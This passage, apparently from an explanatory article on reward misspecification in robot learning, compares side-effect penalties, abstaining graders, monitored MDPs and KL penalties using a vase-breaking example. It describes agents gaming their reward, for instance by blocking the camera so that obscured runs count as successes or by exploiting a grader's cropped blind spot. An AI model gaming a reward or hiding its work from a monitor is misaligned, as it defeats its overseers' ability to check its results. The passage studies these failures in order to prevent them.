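They avoid one kind. If the vase is in view but no criterion mentions it, a penalty for lost options can still protect it.

Side-effect penalties don't help if they use the same cropped image as the reward. If the vase is outside the crop, breaking it doesn't change how easily the robot can reach any possible picture of the shelf, so the relative reachability penalty is zero. Random auxiliary rewards have the same limit, because any reward computed from the crop is the same whether or not the robot breaks the vase. In their survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues list relative reachability as a method for observable side effects.

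The engineer can instead compute the penalty from the policy's own sensors, which may cover the whole room. This needs no labels, and the robot may already have the vase's position. But changes elsewhere in the room can then affect the penalty too. If each future task is to recreate an exact camera image, a moved shadow can make thousands of tasks impossible. The method works better with a list of objects, but that again leaves out cracks and stains. It also needs an estimate of what would have happened by default, and a real robot can't replay the same situation to find out.

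If people can report side effects after deployment, the agent can learn a penalty from their feedback. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a version that puts the task first but allows a fixed loss of task reward, called slack, to reduce side effects. In the vase example, a slack of 0.04 is enough for the robot to take the longer route. The method still depends on someone noticing the damage. Because it puts the task first, the survey warns against using it where side effects threaten safety.

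### When the agent knows that evidence is missing

Most graders have to return a score even when they can't tell what happened. A grader that can abstain avoids this, but the engineer then has to decide what reward to give an abstention during training.

Suppose a robot's arm sometimes blocks the camera. If blocked runs count as successes, the robot will learn to block the camera. If they count as failures, it will learn to keep its work visible, but it may also avoid placing things in drawers. In methods that reinforce runs scoring above average, leaving blocked runs out of training amounts to giving them an average score, so a robot that is about to fail can still gain by covering the lens. VeriCUA can return "uncertain", but when it supplies the reward for training an agent, anything other than "success" counts as zero.

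Monitored Markov decision processes, or Mon-MDPs, model tasks in which the agent can't always observe its reward. The agent still aims to maximize the true reward, but a "monitor" may return ⊥, for "not observed", instead of a number. For example, a supervisor may leave the room, which hides the reward without changing the task. As *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) explains, this differs from the usual partial observability, in which the agent can't fully observe the state of the world. A robot in a Mon-MDP may know exactly where a vase is without observing the penalty for breaking it.

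The agent can sometimes make a reward observable, for instance by pressing a button that turns on the monitor for a small penalty. Optimism about unknown rewards, a standard way to encourage exploration, can fail here. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes an agent that can collect a small coin nearby or a large one further away, but can observe their values only after pressing the button. If it assumes the best about both, they look equally valuable, so it takes the nearer one and never learns that the other was worth more.

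In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) train an agent that spends some runs trying to observe rewards it has never observed. In the other runs, it assumes that any reward it has never observed is the worst possible one. They prove that, with suitable settings, the agent comes close to the best policy for this worst case after a limited number of mistakes.

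In one test, the agent had to cross a grid to a treasure worth 1. Some cells had a reward of −10 that the monitor never revealed. The new agent learned to avoid them, even when the monitor revealed the other rewards only 5% of the time it was on. An earlier algorithm kept entering them. Caution helped in this test because the hidden rewards were bad. If one of those cells had held a larger treasure, the cautious agent would have missed it. Kazemipour and colleagues note that the earlier algorithm can learn to avoid such cells if it starts with pessimistic guesses.

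This approach doesn't work on its own in the vase example, because the pipeline gives the cropped image a score of 0.97 instead of returning ⊥ to show that it couldn't assess the side table. The theory assumes a truthful monitor, which either reveals the true reward or hides it, and a blind spot breaks that assumption by producing a wrong reward. An engineer who has found the blind spot can mark the side table as unmonitored by hand. The robot would then assume the worst about reaching across it and take the longer route. The current algorithm also counts visits to each state, so it works only in worlds with few enough states to list.

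### Why not just train less, or film everything?

A stronger KL penalty is easy to apply and reduces harm. In the theory calculation, the first robot's breakage rate rises to 46% as its success rate rises to 90%. With a KL strength of 1 instead of 0.28, breakage rises only to 26%, but success reaches only 40%. The robot still breaks the vase in half of its successes, so the penalty reduces the damage by making the robot learn less.

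*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the same thing with medical answers. A strong enough KL penalty restored the score on the physicians' criteria, but only because the model stayed close to its untrained state and learned little from the rubric. A KL penalty is more useful against exploits that the starting policy rarely produces, because they take longer to become common and an engineer has time to notice them.

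Filming the whole room addresses the cause more directly, but it brings back the background. Designers cropped that out because changes in it, such as the new colours in the shoe-packing experiment, affected the score. A wider image also gives the reward model more irrelevant details to associate with success, and the policy more ways to exploit those associations.

The engineer can keep the narrow image for judging the cup and use the wide one for a separate check on whether other objects have moved or broken. The check needs a looser tolerance than the 1 mm limit that failed in the drawer experiments. A limit of 20 mm would allow small nudges, but it would also let the robot slide the vase 19 mm closer to the edge of the table.
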